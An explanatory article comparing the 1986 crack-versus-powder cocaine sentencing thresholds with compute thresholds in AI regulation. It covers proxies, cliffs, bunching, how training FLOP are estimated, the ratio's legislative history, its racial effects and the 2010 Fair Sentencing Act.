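# Quantity thresholds in law: the 100-to-1 crack and powder cocaine ratio as a precedent for compute thresholds in AI regulation

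## What is a quantity threshold, and why do laws use one?

A quantity threshold is a fixed number in a law that triggers a duty or penalty for any case at or above it. Legislatures use them in almost every field. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties, and the Dodd-Frank Act puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. Both examples appear in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report, which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

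The U.S. Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986 set prison terms for cocaine dealers by weight. Dealers make crack, a smokable form of cocaine, by heating powder cocaine with baking soda and water. Under the Act, a person guilty of possessing 5.0 grams of crack with intent to distribute it faced 5 to 40 years in prison. A first offender with 4.9 grams faced no minimum and a maximum of 20 years. For powder cocaine, the five-year minimum began at 500 grams, a 100-to-1 ratio that Congress kept until 2010.

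Recent AI laws set a similar threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to adjust a model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model performs well. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A developer that trained a model with 1.01 × 10^26 operations would have had to report to the federal government, but a rival that used 0.99 × 10^26 would not. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

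The two dealers' amounts of crack differ by about 2 percent, and so do the two developers' amounts of computation. Nobody thinks that 2 percent more crack makes someone a different kind of criminal, or that 2 percent more computation makes a safe model dangerous. Crossing the line has much more serious consequences for the dealer, who faces years in prison, than for the developer, who faces reporting and safety duties. But lawmakers built both thresholds in the same way, and the cocaine threshold has a long record of court cases, official studies and sentencing data that shows how it worked in practice, which compute thresholds are too new to have.

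### Why lawmakers choose a number

Congress could have written that serious traffickers must serve at least five years, and left each judge to decide who is serious. Lawyers call that kind of law a standard, and one whose content is fixed in advance a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyzed the economics of choosing between them. Rules typically take more work to write, while standards tend to take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging them afterward. When people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they plan to do, they are more likely to follow it.

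A threshold saves more work when there are more cases, because the legislature drafts it once and courts save time whenever they apply it. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, analyzed 50,273 federal crack cases from 1999 to 2015. Far fewer developers train models with close to 10^26 operations. Ease of application is therefore a weaker argument for a threshold in AI law, and the case for one depends more on the notice it gives developers.

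The case for a quantity threshold is fairly strong for training compute. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because the company needs the figure for its own budget. Safety test results are available only once the model exists, and its effect on society can be seen only after release. A duty to handle training data in a certain way, for example, is of little use if the developer learns only after training that the duty applies.

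Lawmakers also use thresholds because they want equal treatment and distrust discretion. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court considered whether judges could depart from the federal sentencing guidelines because they disagreed with the crack and powder ratio. The government objected that defendants would then receive markedly different sentences depending on which judge they drew. The Court accepted some variation and observed that mandatory minimums set by statute would limit it anyway. A mandatory minimum is a prison term that a judge may not go below, with narrow exceptions, once its conditions are met. The judge therefore loses some power over the sentence, and whoever decides what drug weight to record gains it.

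Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content, before or after people act, from how detailed that content is. A legislature could fix a rule in advance and still make it complicated, with the result depending on weight, role, violence and profit. A threshold on one quantity is both fixed in advance and very simple. Many complaints about thresholds concern the simplicity, and a critic can make them without wanting to leave every case to the discretion of a judge or regulator.

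### Proxies and cliffs

A quantity threshold uses something easy to measure, such as grams or arithmetic operations, as a proxy for what the law is really about. Congress meant the 1986 Act's ten-year minimum for "major" drug dealers and its five-year minimum for "serious" ones, and the Supreme Court described weight as the Act's "sole proxy" for both. In AI regulation, training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, and through them for the harm it might do. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect proxies because they focus on what people can measure, even where the underlying risk can't be fully measured.

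Thresholds also create cliffs, where a tiny change in quantity causes a large jump in consequences. In *Kimbrough*, the government worried that a judge could treat a defendant with 49 grams of crack leniently, while one with 50 grams had to serve at least ten years. Drug Policy Facts, a reference site, gives a starker example about possession without intent to sell, in a passage that draws on a 1991 report by the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines. A first offender with 5.1 grams of crack had to serve at least five years, while one with 5.0 grams could be sentenced to at most one year.

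The increase in penalty at a threshold can be large or small. The 1986 Act named only two weights for each drug, while the Commission's guidelines spread the same ratio over a whole range of weights, so penalties rose in smaller steps. The increase in actual sentences can also be smaller than the one in the statute, since a judge may already be giving long sentences just below the line. How everyone involved behaves depends on how much they expect to gain or lose by crossing it.

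Because a proxy never matches its target exactly, a threshold makes two kinds of error. Legal writers call a rule overinclusive when it catches cases it shouldn't, such as a courier who carries 50 grams across town for a small fee and meets a test that Congress meant for major dealers. They call it underinclusive when it misses cases it should catch, such as an organizer who keeps only a few grams at hand, if no one can prove that the organizer handled more. In AI, a compute threshold would wrongly catch a very large model with harmless abilities and miss a small but dangerous one, such as a model made by distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model).

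Raising a threshold reduces the number of cases the law wrongly catches but increases the number it wrongly misses. Lowering it does the reverse, and only a better proxy reduces both errors. The two errors are also not equally harmful, and the difference depends on what else the law contains. A crack seller just under the 5-gram threshold still faced up to 20 years in prison, while a model just under a compute threshold may get no official scrutiny.

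### Four ways a threshold can fail

If the proxy is a poor choice, the number sorts cases badly from the day the law takes effect. *Kimbrough* gives the example of a major supplier of powder cocaine who could receive a shorter sentence than the low-level dealer who bought the powder and converted it into crack.

A fixed threshold can also become a worse proxy as conditions change. AI developers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of compute, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that compute thresholds may need very frequent updates.

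People who would gain from a different number also find ways to produce one, whether or not the proxy was good.

Slow correction does little harm while the number is sound, but it determines how long people live with the other faults. Changing the number can fix drift for a time, but it doesn't help when the proxy measures the wrong thing, and it moves the point at which people benefit from adjusting their quantities. That is presumably why Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the value.

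### Bunching and missing mass

In 1983, Frank Easterbrook, a legal scholar who later became a federal judge, imagined a rule requiring prosecutors to bring every case involving a sale of more than 50 grams of cocaine and no others. In the passage, which Tuttle quotes, he warned that such rules have arbitrary and unexpected results familiar to tax and welfare lawyers: "People will change their conduct to take advantage of lacunae," or gaps. Three years later, Congress made 50 grams of crack the trigger for a ten-year minimum sentence.

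Dealers are the obvious people to change their conduct, since they can carry less at a time, but Tuttle applies the warning to prosecutors. The law counts all the drugs for which a defendant is responsible, which can be more than the police seized, so a prosecutor has some room to increase the weight. Prosecutors may want to reach the threshold because a mandatory minimum secures a longer sentence or gives them leverage in plea bargaining. With AI, the developer has more control over the total than the regulator does, because the developer both plans the training run and counts the operations. The regulator can still raise or lower the total by deciding which operations to include.

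Adjustment to a threshold shows up in the data. Suppose a law imposes a penalty at 100 grams, and that without the law 490 cases would be spread smoothly between 60 and 129 grams. The figures in this table are invented.

| Grams recorded | No threshold | Enforcer moves cases up | Regulated party moves cases down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70–79 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| 80–89 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
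| 90–99 | 70 | 40 | 130 |
| 100–109 | 60 | 120 | 30 |
| 110–119 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 120–129 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

If the enforcer gains from the penalty and controls the number, cases in the band just above the line double from 60 to 120. This excess of cases on one side of a threshold is called bunching. The 60 extra cases come from between 70 and 99 grams, where the table shows a matching shortage, called the missing mass, that is largest just under the line. If the people who would suffer the penalty control the number, the bunching occurs at 90 to 99 grams and the missing mass lies above the line.

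A pile-up of cases at 100 to 109 grams does not by itself show who caused it. It could also form because prosecutors and defendants bargained down from higher weights, an explanation Tuttle finds in earlier work on drug sentencing. There would then be fewer cases than expected above that range, so a researcher has to check for this gap before concluding who caused the pile-up.

Cases also cluster at round amounts such as 50, 100 and 500 grams, whether or not a penalty starts there. A sound test therefore needs a comparison, preferably the same distribution from before the threshold existed. Congress unintentionally provided one in 2010, when it raised the threshold for the ten-year mandatory minimum for crack from 50 grams to 280, a weight at which Tuttle found no earlier bunching. The AI thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 are also round numbers, and with only a few dozen training runs to sort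 into bands, chance alone could produce a cluster or a gap.

### How developers estimate training compute

A laboratory can put crack on a scale. For a training run, developers have to calculate. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

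Tokens are the word fragments that developers cut text into, and a token that the model processes twice counts twice. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a paper on language model design, explains where the six comes from. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes twice as many operations, which adds four more. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, their early study of how performance grows with size. They left out the computation that relates tokens to one another across a passage, which is relatively small unless the passage is very long for the size of the model.

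Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. The model is at almost four times the European threshold and well below 10^26. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

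Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many other models use a "mixture of experts" design that activates only some parameters at a time, and the formula counts only those. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists one called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Trinity Large is nearly as big as Meta's model and was trained on slightly more text, yet took about a twenty-ninth of the computation. Only Meta's model exceeds the European compute threshold, though a threshold on parameters would treat the two alike.

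Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act give the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilization, the total is about 10^23 operations. This method suits models that the short formula does not fit, and a data center operator could check the figures it uses.

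The Commission lets developers choose either method, provided that in their best judgment the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model whose true total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold.

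## How did Congress arrive at 100 to 1, and what was the weight meant to measure?

In June 1986 Len Bias, a basketball player whom the Boston Celtics had just drafted in the first round, died after using cocaine. Alarm about crack was already high, and Congress hurried to pass a drug law before the November elections. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cocaine and Federal Sentencing Policy* (2002) describes how members skipped much of their usual procedure. No committee held hearings on the bill that became the Anti-Drug Abuse Act, and neither chamber issued a report explaining it. Members amended it well over 100 times between September 10 and October 27. Senator Charles Mathias called it "a moving target," and Robert Dole, the Senate majority leader, conceded that editorials accusing Congress of rushing were probably right to some extent. Congress had asked the executive branch for a study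 of crack, but the National Drug Enforcement Policy Board's *Report to Congress on Crack Cocaine* (1986) is dated September, when members were already debating the weights.

Several ratios were in play at once. These are the weights that would have triggered the five-year minimum:

| Bill | Crack | Powder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, September 10 | 20 g | 1,000 g | 50 to 1 |
| Reagan administration's bill, September 23 | 25 g | 500 g | 20 to 1 |
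| Act as passed, October | 5 g | 500 g | 100 to 1 |

The House bill set the threshold for the ten-year minimum at 100 grams of crack or 5,000 grams of powder. The Act kept the powder weight and halved the crack weight to 50 grams.

The Commission describes the ratio as climbing rapidly from 20 to 100, but the dates it gives look more like those of competing proposals. Senator James Sasser was already defending weights of 5 and 50 grams of crack on September 9, two weeks before Dole introduced the administration's milder bill. The Commission found no authoritative explanation of why Congress settled on 100. The remaining evidence is a handful of speeches, which point to two different ideas of what the weight was for.

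### Traffickers or doses

The better documented theory is that Congress used weight to measure a dealer's rank. A House subcommittee that had worked on an earlier bill wanted federal agents and prosecutors to spend their limited time on two groups, "major" and "serious" traffickers. Major traffickers were manufacturers or heads of organizations that supplied very large quantities. Serious traffickers managed the retail trade, for example by packaging substantial amounts of crack into vials. Senator Robert Byrd told colleagues that the amount of drugs would identify the kingpins.

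The subcommittee's chairman, William Hughes, explained that its weights were the smallest quantities that a trafficker at each level would be likely to control. The crack thresholds were 20 grams for a serious trafficker and 100 grams for a major one. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cocaine and Federal Sentencing Policy* (1997) adds that Congress consulted drug enforcement experts about the markets of the time. But Congress then lowered the thresholds to 5 and 50 grams, and nobody explained why these smaller amounts should identify the same levels of trafficker.

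Senator Lawton Chiles gave a different reason for the lower weights. He told the Senate that five grams of crack could produce 100 doses, and that anyone who possessed that much should "have the book thrown at them." On this view, the weight measured the harm the drug could do, and the dealer's rank hardly mattered. The Commission thought Congress might have set aside rank as the basis for the crack weights, but found the record ambiguous because Sasser had said that a person with 50 grams was a major trafficker.

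Chiles's arithmetic was poor. The Commission estimated that 5 grams of crack makes 10 to 50 doses and 500 grams of powder makes 2,500 to 5,000. For the two amounts to do equal harm, a dose of crack would have to be 50 to 500 times as harmful as a dose of powder.

Congress went further in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1988, which created the five-year minimum for possessing crack without intent to sell it. For a first offender, it was the only federal mandatory minimum for simple possession of any drug. Someone caught with powder for personal use faced at most a year. The law rested on a presumption that anyone with more than 5 grams of crack was dealing, although 5 grams could be as few as ten doses. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's 1995 *Report on Cocaine and Federal Sentencing Policy*, the first of its four reports on the subject, found that the average possession sentence in 1993 was 30.6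 months for crack and 3.2 months for powder.

### From two weights to every weight

When Congress passed the 1986 Act, the Commission was writing its first sentencing guidelines, which give each offense a level and convert the level, together with the defendant's criminal record, into a range of months. It placed the Act's two weights for each form of cocaine on this scale and extended the ratio above and below them. Three of the resulting steps, as they stood until late 2007, show the pattern for a defendant with little or no record:

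| Offense level | Crack | Powder | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 to 5 g | 400 to 500 g | 51–63 |
| 26 | 5 to 20 g | 500 g to 2 kg | 63–78 |
| 32 | 50 to 150 g | 5 to 15 kg | 121–151 |

The guidelines softened the jump in sentences at 5 grams, since the range just below that weight was only about a year shorter, but they could not remove it. A judge could go below 60 months for a defendant with slightly less than 5 grams who had pleaded guilty or played a minor part, but not for one with slightly more. The jump therefore mattered most to the defendants with the best claim to leniency. In 1994 Congress created an exception, called the safety valve, for some nonviolent first offenders in low-level roles.

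The sentencing guidelines also applied the ratio to people whom Congress had not mentioned. A seller with 2 grams of crack had too little to trigger any mandatory minimum, but the guidelines treated that amount like 200 grams of powder.

The 100-to-1 ratio applied to weight, and its effect on sentence length was much smaller. Loshin's *Beyond the Clash of Disparities* (2007) calculated that, for equal weights, the guidelines produced crack sentences about three times as long as powder sentences at the median. The multiple ranged from one to eight and was largest for intermediate weights. For defendants with roughly 50 to 150 grams in 1993, the U.S. Sentencing Commission found a median sentence of 120 months for crack and 18 months for powder.

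The gap between the overall average sentences was much smaller, because the typical powder defendant had handled far more of the drug. The averages therefore hide most of the ratio's effect. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cocaine and Federal Sentencing Policy* (2007) gives average sentences of 124 months for crack and 99 for powder in 1992, and 122 and 85 in 2006.

### One supplier and 75 sellers

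Nearly all crack in the United States begins as imported powder. Under ideal conditions, a gram of pure powder makes about 0.89 grams of crack, so a dealer can turn 5.6 grams of powder into the 5 grams that triggered the five-year minimum. Cocaine left as powder triggered the same minimum only at 500 grams, so the law was about 89 times as strict once someone had cooked the powder into crack.

Suppose a supplier sells 450 grams of powder cocaine to 75 street sellers, 6 grams each. Each seller cooks the powder into about 5.3 grams of crack. None of the 76 people has a criminal record, and a court convicts each of them for the form and amount of the drug they handled.

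| | Supplier | Each seller |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 450 g powder | 5.3 g crack |
| Mandatory minimum | none | 60 months |
| Guideline range before adjustments | 51–63 months | 63–78 months |

Every seller faces a longer sentence than the person who supplied them all. If the supplier had cooked all the powder into crack before selling it, it would have made about 400 grams, eight times the 50 grams needed for a ten-year minimum.

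In this example, prosecutors could still reach the supplier by proving another 50 grams of powder or by showing that the supplier had joined in the crack sales. A judge could also add time for leading others. But the reversal did occur in practice. In a sample of cases from 2005, the U.S. Sentencing Commission found that street-level crack dealers received 97 months on average and powder wholesalers 78. Powder importers and other high-level suppliers averaged 122 months. Part of the gap between the crack dealers and the wholesalers reflects the crack dealers' criminal records and weapons rather than the ratio.

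### Did weight find the right people?

To test the theory of ranks, the Commission's staff read the offense descriptions in court files and gave each defendant the most serious role the file supported. In 2000, about two-thirds of federal crack defendants were street-level dealers. Only 5.9 percent had the kind of role Congress had in mind for the five-year penalty, such as manager or supervisor, and 15.2 percent had roles that matched the ten-year penalty, such as importer, organizer or wholesaler. By 2005, the share of street-level dealers had fallen to 55.4 percent and the share of wholesalers had risen from 9.1 to 22.7 percent.

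If anything, the method made the law look better targeted than it was, because anyone who had once sold any amount to another dealer counted as a wholesaler. More than a third of the crack wholesalers in the 2005 sample usually did less serious work. Even so, most crack defendants were below the ranks that Congress had described. Mandatory minimums still applied to them, including 73.4 percent of the street-level dealers in that sample.

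Was the number too low, or was weight the wrong thing to measure? The typical weights for each role help to separate the two faults. Hillier and Sands (2009), in *Restoring Fairness to Sentencing*, gave a Senate subcommittee the Commission's figures for crack cases in 2000. They are federal public defenders and were arguing for equal treatment of crack and powder, but the medians are the Commission's own:

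| Role in crack cases | Median weight |
|---|---|
| Street-level dealer | 52 g |
| Cook | 180 g |
| Manager | 253 g |
| Courier | 338 g |
| High-level supplier | 2,962 g |

Weight did partly reflect a dealer's role, since the typical high-level supplier had handled more than 50 times as much crack as the typical street dealer. But the 50-gram threshold for a "major" trafficker was too low, and it caught about half of all the street-level dealers in federal court. In 1997, the Commission had similarly concluded that the lower threshold, 5 grams, was typical of a retail dealer.

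Moving the threshold could have fixed that problem, but it could not have put managers above the threshold and couriers below it. The typical courier had handled more crack than the typical manager, because couriers move large loads that belong to other people.

The same problem appears with powder, even though nobody thought its thresholds especially low. Couriers were the largest group of powder defendants in 2005, at 33.1 percent. About 81 percent of them faced a mandatory minimum, compared with 95 percent of importers and high-level suppliers. A 1-to-1 ratio at the powder weights would have spared many crack sellers a mandatory minimum, but it would not have changed the penalties for powder couriers.

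### What Congress believed about crack

If the weight was meant to measure harm, defending the ratio requires showing that crack is more harmful than powder. Members of Congress believed that crack was extremely addictive, caused violent crime, endangered users' lives and babies exposed before birth, attracted young people, and was cheap and easy to make. Some of this was right. The Commission accepted in all its reports that crack could deserve somewhat higher penalties than powder, but objected to the size of the difference.

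Crack and powder have the same effects once they reach the brain, but how people take them changes how quickly the high comes and how long it lasts. Smoked crack reaches the brain in about 19 seconds, has its strongest mental effect within a minute and wears off in 10 to 20 minutes. Snorted powder takes up to 20 minutes to peak and wears off in 45 to 60 minutes. A faster and shorter high encourages people to repeat the dose, so the typical crack user runs a greater risk of addiction than the typical powder user. Injected powder acts much like smoked crack, but only 2.8 percent of recent cocaine users in a 1999 survey had injected it.

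Loshin cites an estimate that the risk of addiction is 50 times as high for crack as for powder. In 2002, the U.S. Sentencing Commission thought that nobody could measure the difference precisely, and that addictiveness alone did not appear to justify a 100-to-1 ratio. The ratio can also be checked against the treatment of heroin. The five-year minimum began at 100 grams for heroin and 5 grams for crack, so Congress treated a gram of crack as equal to 20 grams of heroin.

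The fear of harm to unborn children proved to be the weakest of Congress's reasons. Researchers found that prenatal exposure to crack had the same effects as exposure to powder, and that these were much milder than first predicted, similar to the effects of tobacco and less severe than those of alcohol. Crack use among young people also did not spread as widely as Congress feared, and in both 2000 and 2005 fewer than 1 percent of federal crack cases involved a sale to a minor.

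Price is a better argument for the ratio. In 1986 Representative John LaFalce contrasted powder at $100 or more a gram with two small pieces of crack for about $10. A drug sold for $10 reaches poorer and younger customers, and Loshin adds that larger profits made crack attractive to gangs. But much of the difference in price came from portion size, since dealers sold crack in pieces of a tenth to half a gram. Hillier and Sands cite prices from a government-commissioned study showing that by late 2007 a pure gram cost about $68 as crack and $73 as powder. At those prices, the weight that triggered five years in prison was worth about $340 for crack and $37,000 for powder, so if the law aimed to make dealing less profitable, it was harshest where the least money was involved.

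The most serious charge against crack was violence, and in the 1980s there was evidence for it. Loshin cites research that attributed 60 percent of New York City's drug-related homicides in 1988 to crack, and another study that linked the drug to a 5 percent rise in violent and property crime between 1984 and 1989. The Commission agreed in 1997 that crack was more strongly connected than powder to gangs, guns and street violence.

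Its later case files show how many defendants that description fitted:

| Share of federal cases, 2005 | Crack | Powder |
|---|---|---|
| Someone involved had a weapon or access to one | 42.7% | 27.0% |
| The defendant had a weapon or access to one | 32.4% | 15.7% |
| The defendant used a weapon | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Violence or a credible threat by anyone involved | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| Injury or death | 5.5% | 3.1% |

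These figures cannot prove that Congress misjudged crack violence in 1986, because crack markets had calmed by 2005 and experts told the Commission that the dealers had grown older. They do show a problem with using weight to punish violence. Roughly nine in ten crack cases involved no violence or threats, but the low threshold raised the sentence in all of them. Sellers with the same weight of crack started from the same sentencing level whether or not they had hurt anyone. The guidelines added time for possessing a weapon, and prosecutors could bring a separate gun charge. The Commission argued that sentences should rise for the people who did the harm, which would have left less need to use weight as a proxy for violence.

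### Who served the longer sentences

Black defendants made up 91.4 percent of federal crack defendants in 1992, 84.7 percent in 2000 and 81.8 percent in 2006. Among powder defendants, the Black share was 27.2, 30.5 and 27.0 percent in the same years, while the Hispanic share rose from 39.8 to 57.5 percent. The U.S. Sentencing Commission noted in 1997 that most crack users, by contrast, were white.

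The U.S. Sentencing Commission found no evidence that racial bias lay behind the law, and Loshin reports that no federal appeals court would strike down the ratio as a denial of equal protection. But in a study for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which the Commission summarized in 1995, Douglas McDonald and Kenneth Carlson compared federal sentences from 1986 to 1990 and found that the ratio had a large effect. They concluded that if courts had sentenced crack and powder traffickers identically for the same weight, the sentencing gap between Black and white cocaine traffickers would have disappeared and even slightly reversed.

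*Crack as Proxy* (2018) compared how readily federal prosecutors' offices brought crack charges, after accounting for the strength and seriousness of their cases. It found that districts that prosecuted crack more aggressively had greater inequality between Black and white defendants in conviction rates across all federal crimes, and somewhat greater inequality in sentences. The comparison cannot establish that crack policy caused the wider inequality, because the same offices may have been harsher toward Black defendants in general.

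Some Black scholars and politicians feared that the state would repeat an old injustice by ignoring crime against Black victims. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy, whom Loshin quotes, argued that crack dealers mostly harmed Black neighborhoods, so a law that deterred them could help Black Americans as a group, even if most of the people it imprisoned were Black. Research that Loshin cites supports the premise that crack did more harm in Black neighborhoods. It linked crack to higher homicide rates among Black men and to more low-weight births and child deaths in Black communities, with no apparent effect in white ones.

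Kennedy's argument justifies serious enforcement against crack, but it supports the 100-to-1 ratio only if longer terms for small sellers made those neighborhoods safer, and the evidence for that was poor. In a 2004 review that Hillier and Sands quote, the Commission found that new sellers quickly replaced imprisoned ones as long as demand stayed high. Twenty-seven federal judges, all former chief federal prosecutors in their districts, told Congress in 1997 that the longer crack sentences did not appear to deter dealers any better than the powder sentences. Representative Charles Rangel, whose New York district included Harlem, had warned in March 1986 that crack was making cocaine affordable to the young, but by 1997 he was sponsoring a bill to lower crack penalties to the level for powder.

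## What did the Fair Sentencing Act change, and why did it take 24 years?

Congress passed the 1986 Act by 392 to 16 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate, according to LAPPA (2023), a group that drafts model state laws. By 1995 the U.S. Sentencing Commission had concluded that the 100-to-1 ratio was a mistake, and it spent the next 15 years trying to change it. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the crack thresholds to 28 and 280 grams and left the powder thresholds unchanged.

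The Commission could rewrite its sentencing guidelines, and the new version would take effect unless Congress passed a law to stop it. But it could only recommend changes to the mandatory minimums, which were set by statute.

In 1995 the U.S. Sentencing Commission voted four to three for guidelines that treated equal weights of crack and powder alike and added time for violence and other harms associated with crack. The Commission's *Report to the Congress* (2015) describes how Congress rejected the amendment before it took effect. Congress had never blocked a guideline change before. It told the Commission to study the matter again, on the understanding that crack sentences should generally be longer than sentences for the same weight of powder.

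The amendment's equal guidelines would have helped people below the 5-gram threshold a great deal, but they would also have made the cliff at 5 grams much higher until Congress moved the threshold too. Under the powder guidelines of the time, a first offender with 4.9 grams of crack would have faced a range of 10 to 16 months. With 5 grams, the statute would still have required 60 months.

The Commission's later proposals were more cautious. These are the weights at which the five-year penalty would have begun, along with those in a Senate bill from the same period:

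| Proposal | Crack | Powder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 1995 | 500 g | 500 g | 1 to 1 |
| Commission, 1997 | 25 to 75 g | 125 to 375 g | about 5 to 1 |
| Senators Jeff Sessions and Orrin Hatch, 2001 | 20 g | 400 g | 20 to 1 |
| Commission, 2002 | at least 25 g | 500 g | at most 20 to 1 |

The Commission's preferred ratio rose from 1-to-1 to 20-to-1 in seven years, although newer evidence suggested that crack's harms were, if anything, milder than previously thought. The Commission probably based its later figures partly on what it thought Congress would accept.

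### Why Congress left the number alone

When Congress does nothing, an amendment to the sentencing guidelines takes effect, but a statutory threshold stays in place. Reformers therefore needed a majority in both chambers and a president's signature, while their opponents only had to prevent a vote. A compute threshold in a statute likewise tends to stay at its first value, unless the law lets a regulator change it.

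Members of Congress who disliked the ratio also disagreed about how to narrow it. They could raise the crack weights, which would shorten sentences, or lower the powder weights, which would lengthen them. In 1999 the Senate approved an amendment that would have cut the powder threshold for the five-year minimum from 500 grams to 50, reducing the ratio to 10 to 1 without shortening crack sentences. It never became law. In 2002 the Justice Department told the Commission that crack penalties were appropriate and that any narrowing should come from tougher penalties for powder.

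Each side therefore had something to fear from reopening the law. A member of Congress who voted for higher crack thresholds could expect an election opponent to call it a vote for drug dealers. Advocates of equal treatment could end up with equally harsh sentences for both drugs, or with a partial reform that removed the pressure for a full one. Most of those who stood to gain were defendants and prisoners, who had little political influence.

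### The guidelines changed first

In 2007 the Commission made a smaller change, lowering the offense level for crack by two, and this time Congress did not block it. For a first offender with 50 to 150 grams, the sentencing range fell from 121–151 months to 97–121. The old ranges had started just above the mandatory minimums, while the new ones included them. The Commission later made the change retroactive.

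The Supreme Court decided *Kimbrough v. United States* a few weeks after the amendment took effect. The Court had already made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and this case tested whether judges could reject the ratio. Derrick Kimbrough had pleaded guilty in Virginia to dealing crack and powder and to having a gun. The guidelines recommended 228 to 270 months in prison. The trial judge noted that the range would have been 97 to 106 months if all the cocaine had been powder, and sentenced him to 180 months.

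The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that the Commission had taken the ratio from the 1986 Act rather than from its usual study of past sentences, so a judge could reasonably find the result too harsh. In *Spears v. United States* (2009), the Court confirmed that judges could replace 100 to 1 with a ratio of their own.

But the judge in Kimbrough's case could not have gone below 180 months, the sum of the ten-year minimum for 50 grams of crack and a separate five-year minimum for the gun. Kimbrough was responsible for 56 grams. With 7 grams less, the lowest possible sentence would have been 120 months. Judges could now disagree with the ratio, but they still had to impose the minimum sentences triggered by the two thresholds that Congress had written into the statute.

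### Why 18 and not 1?

Senator Richard Durbin's bill, introduced in 2009, would have treated crack and powder equally. It reached the Senate floor only after Durbin and Sessions, a former federal prosecutor, agreed to raise the crack thresholds but keep them below those for powder. The Senate then passed it by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote, so no member had to cast a recorded floor vote. President Obama signed it on August 3, 2010.

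The figure of 18 comes from simple arithmetic:

500 ÷ 28 = 5,000 ÷ 280 ≈ 17.9

An exact ratio of 18 would have put the lower threshold at 27.8 grams, so Congress seems to have chosen the weight and accepted the resulting ratio. Twenty-eight grams is almost exactly an ounce, a common unit in the drug trade, so the threshold has some connection to how dealers work. But this does not show that someone with an ounce of crack is as serious a trafficker as someone with 500 grams of powder.

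The new ratio of 18 to 1 was much closer to the evidence than the old one, but it was a political compromise. None of the Commission's four reports derives a ratio of 18, though they support the weaker claim that the ratio should be no higher than 20. Representative Bobby Scott, who had sponsored a House bill to end the disparity, called 18 to 1 "a hard-fought compromise" in a statement printed by the North Dallas Gazette. Gotsch, in *After the War on Drugs*, also describes the Act as a compromise that fell short of what civil rights groups had sought for two decades.

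The change removed the worst reversals. Under the new guidelines, a street seller with 5.3 grams of crack and no record faced no mandatory minimum and a range of 21 to 27 months, while the supplier of 450 grams of powder still faced 51 to 63 months. But the same problem remained at higher weights. It takes about 31.5 grams of powder to make 28 grams of crack, so that supplier could still supply 14 sellers who would each face a five-year minimum that did not apply to the supplier. The law was now about 16 times as strict once the powder was cooked, down from 89.

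### Possession and role

The Act also ended the five-year minimum for possessing crack without intent to sell it, one of the harshest parts of the 1988 law. This change affected few people. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counted fewer than 50 federal cases of simple crack possession each year from 2005, and fewer than ten in 2013.

Congress also told the Commission to give more weight to what a defendant had done, whatever the drug. The new guidelines added two offense levels for violence or credible threats, for bribing a law enforcement official, and for keeping premises to make or distribute drugs. They also added two levels for leaders who, for example, drew vulnerable people into the crime. A defendant with a minimal role could no longer start above level 32, however large the drug weight. Such defendants could receive a further reduction if a partner or relative had drawn them in, or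 if they had acted under threat.

These provisions dealt with role and violence directly instead of through weight, but courts rarely applied them. Among 20,977 federal drug trafficking cases in fiscal year 2014:

| Provision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Premises for making or distributing drugs | 919 | 4.4% |
| Leader with further aggravating conduct | 159 | 0.8% |
| Violence or threats | 141 | 0.7% |
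| Cap for a minimal role | 68 | 0.3% |
| Further reduction for a minimal role | 54 | 0.3% |
| Bribery | 13 | 0.1% |

Older provisions on guns and leadership already covered some of this conduct, so the small numbers leave out some cases in which role or violence affected the sentence. Drug weight still determined most of the starting sentence.

### What happened to sentences

Congress had asked the Commission to report on the Act's effects within five years, and the Commission compared federal cases from before and after the change. The number of crack defendants sentenced each year fell by half, from 4,730 in 2010 to 2,366 in 2014. Crack had been the most common drug in 36 of the 94 federal districts, but by 2014 this was true in only nine.

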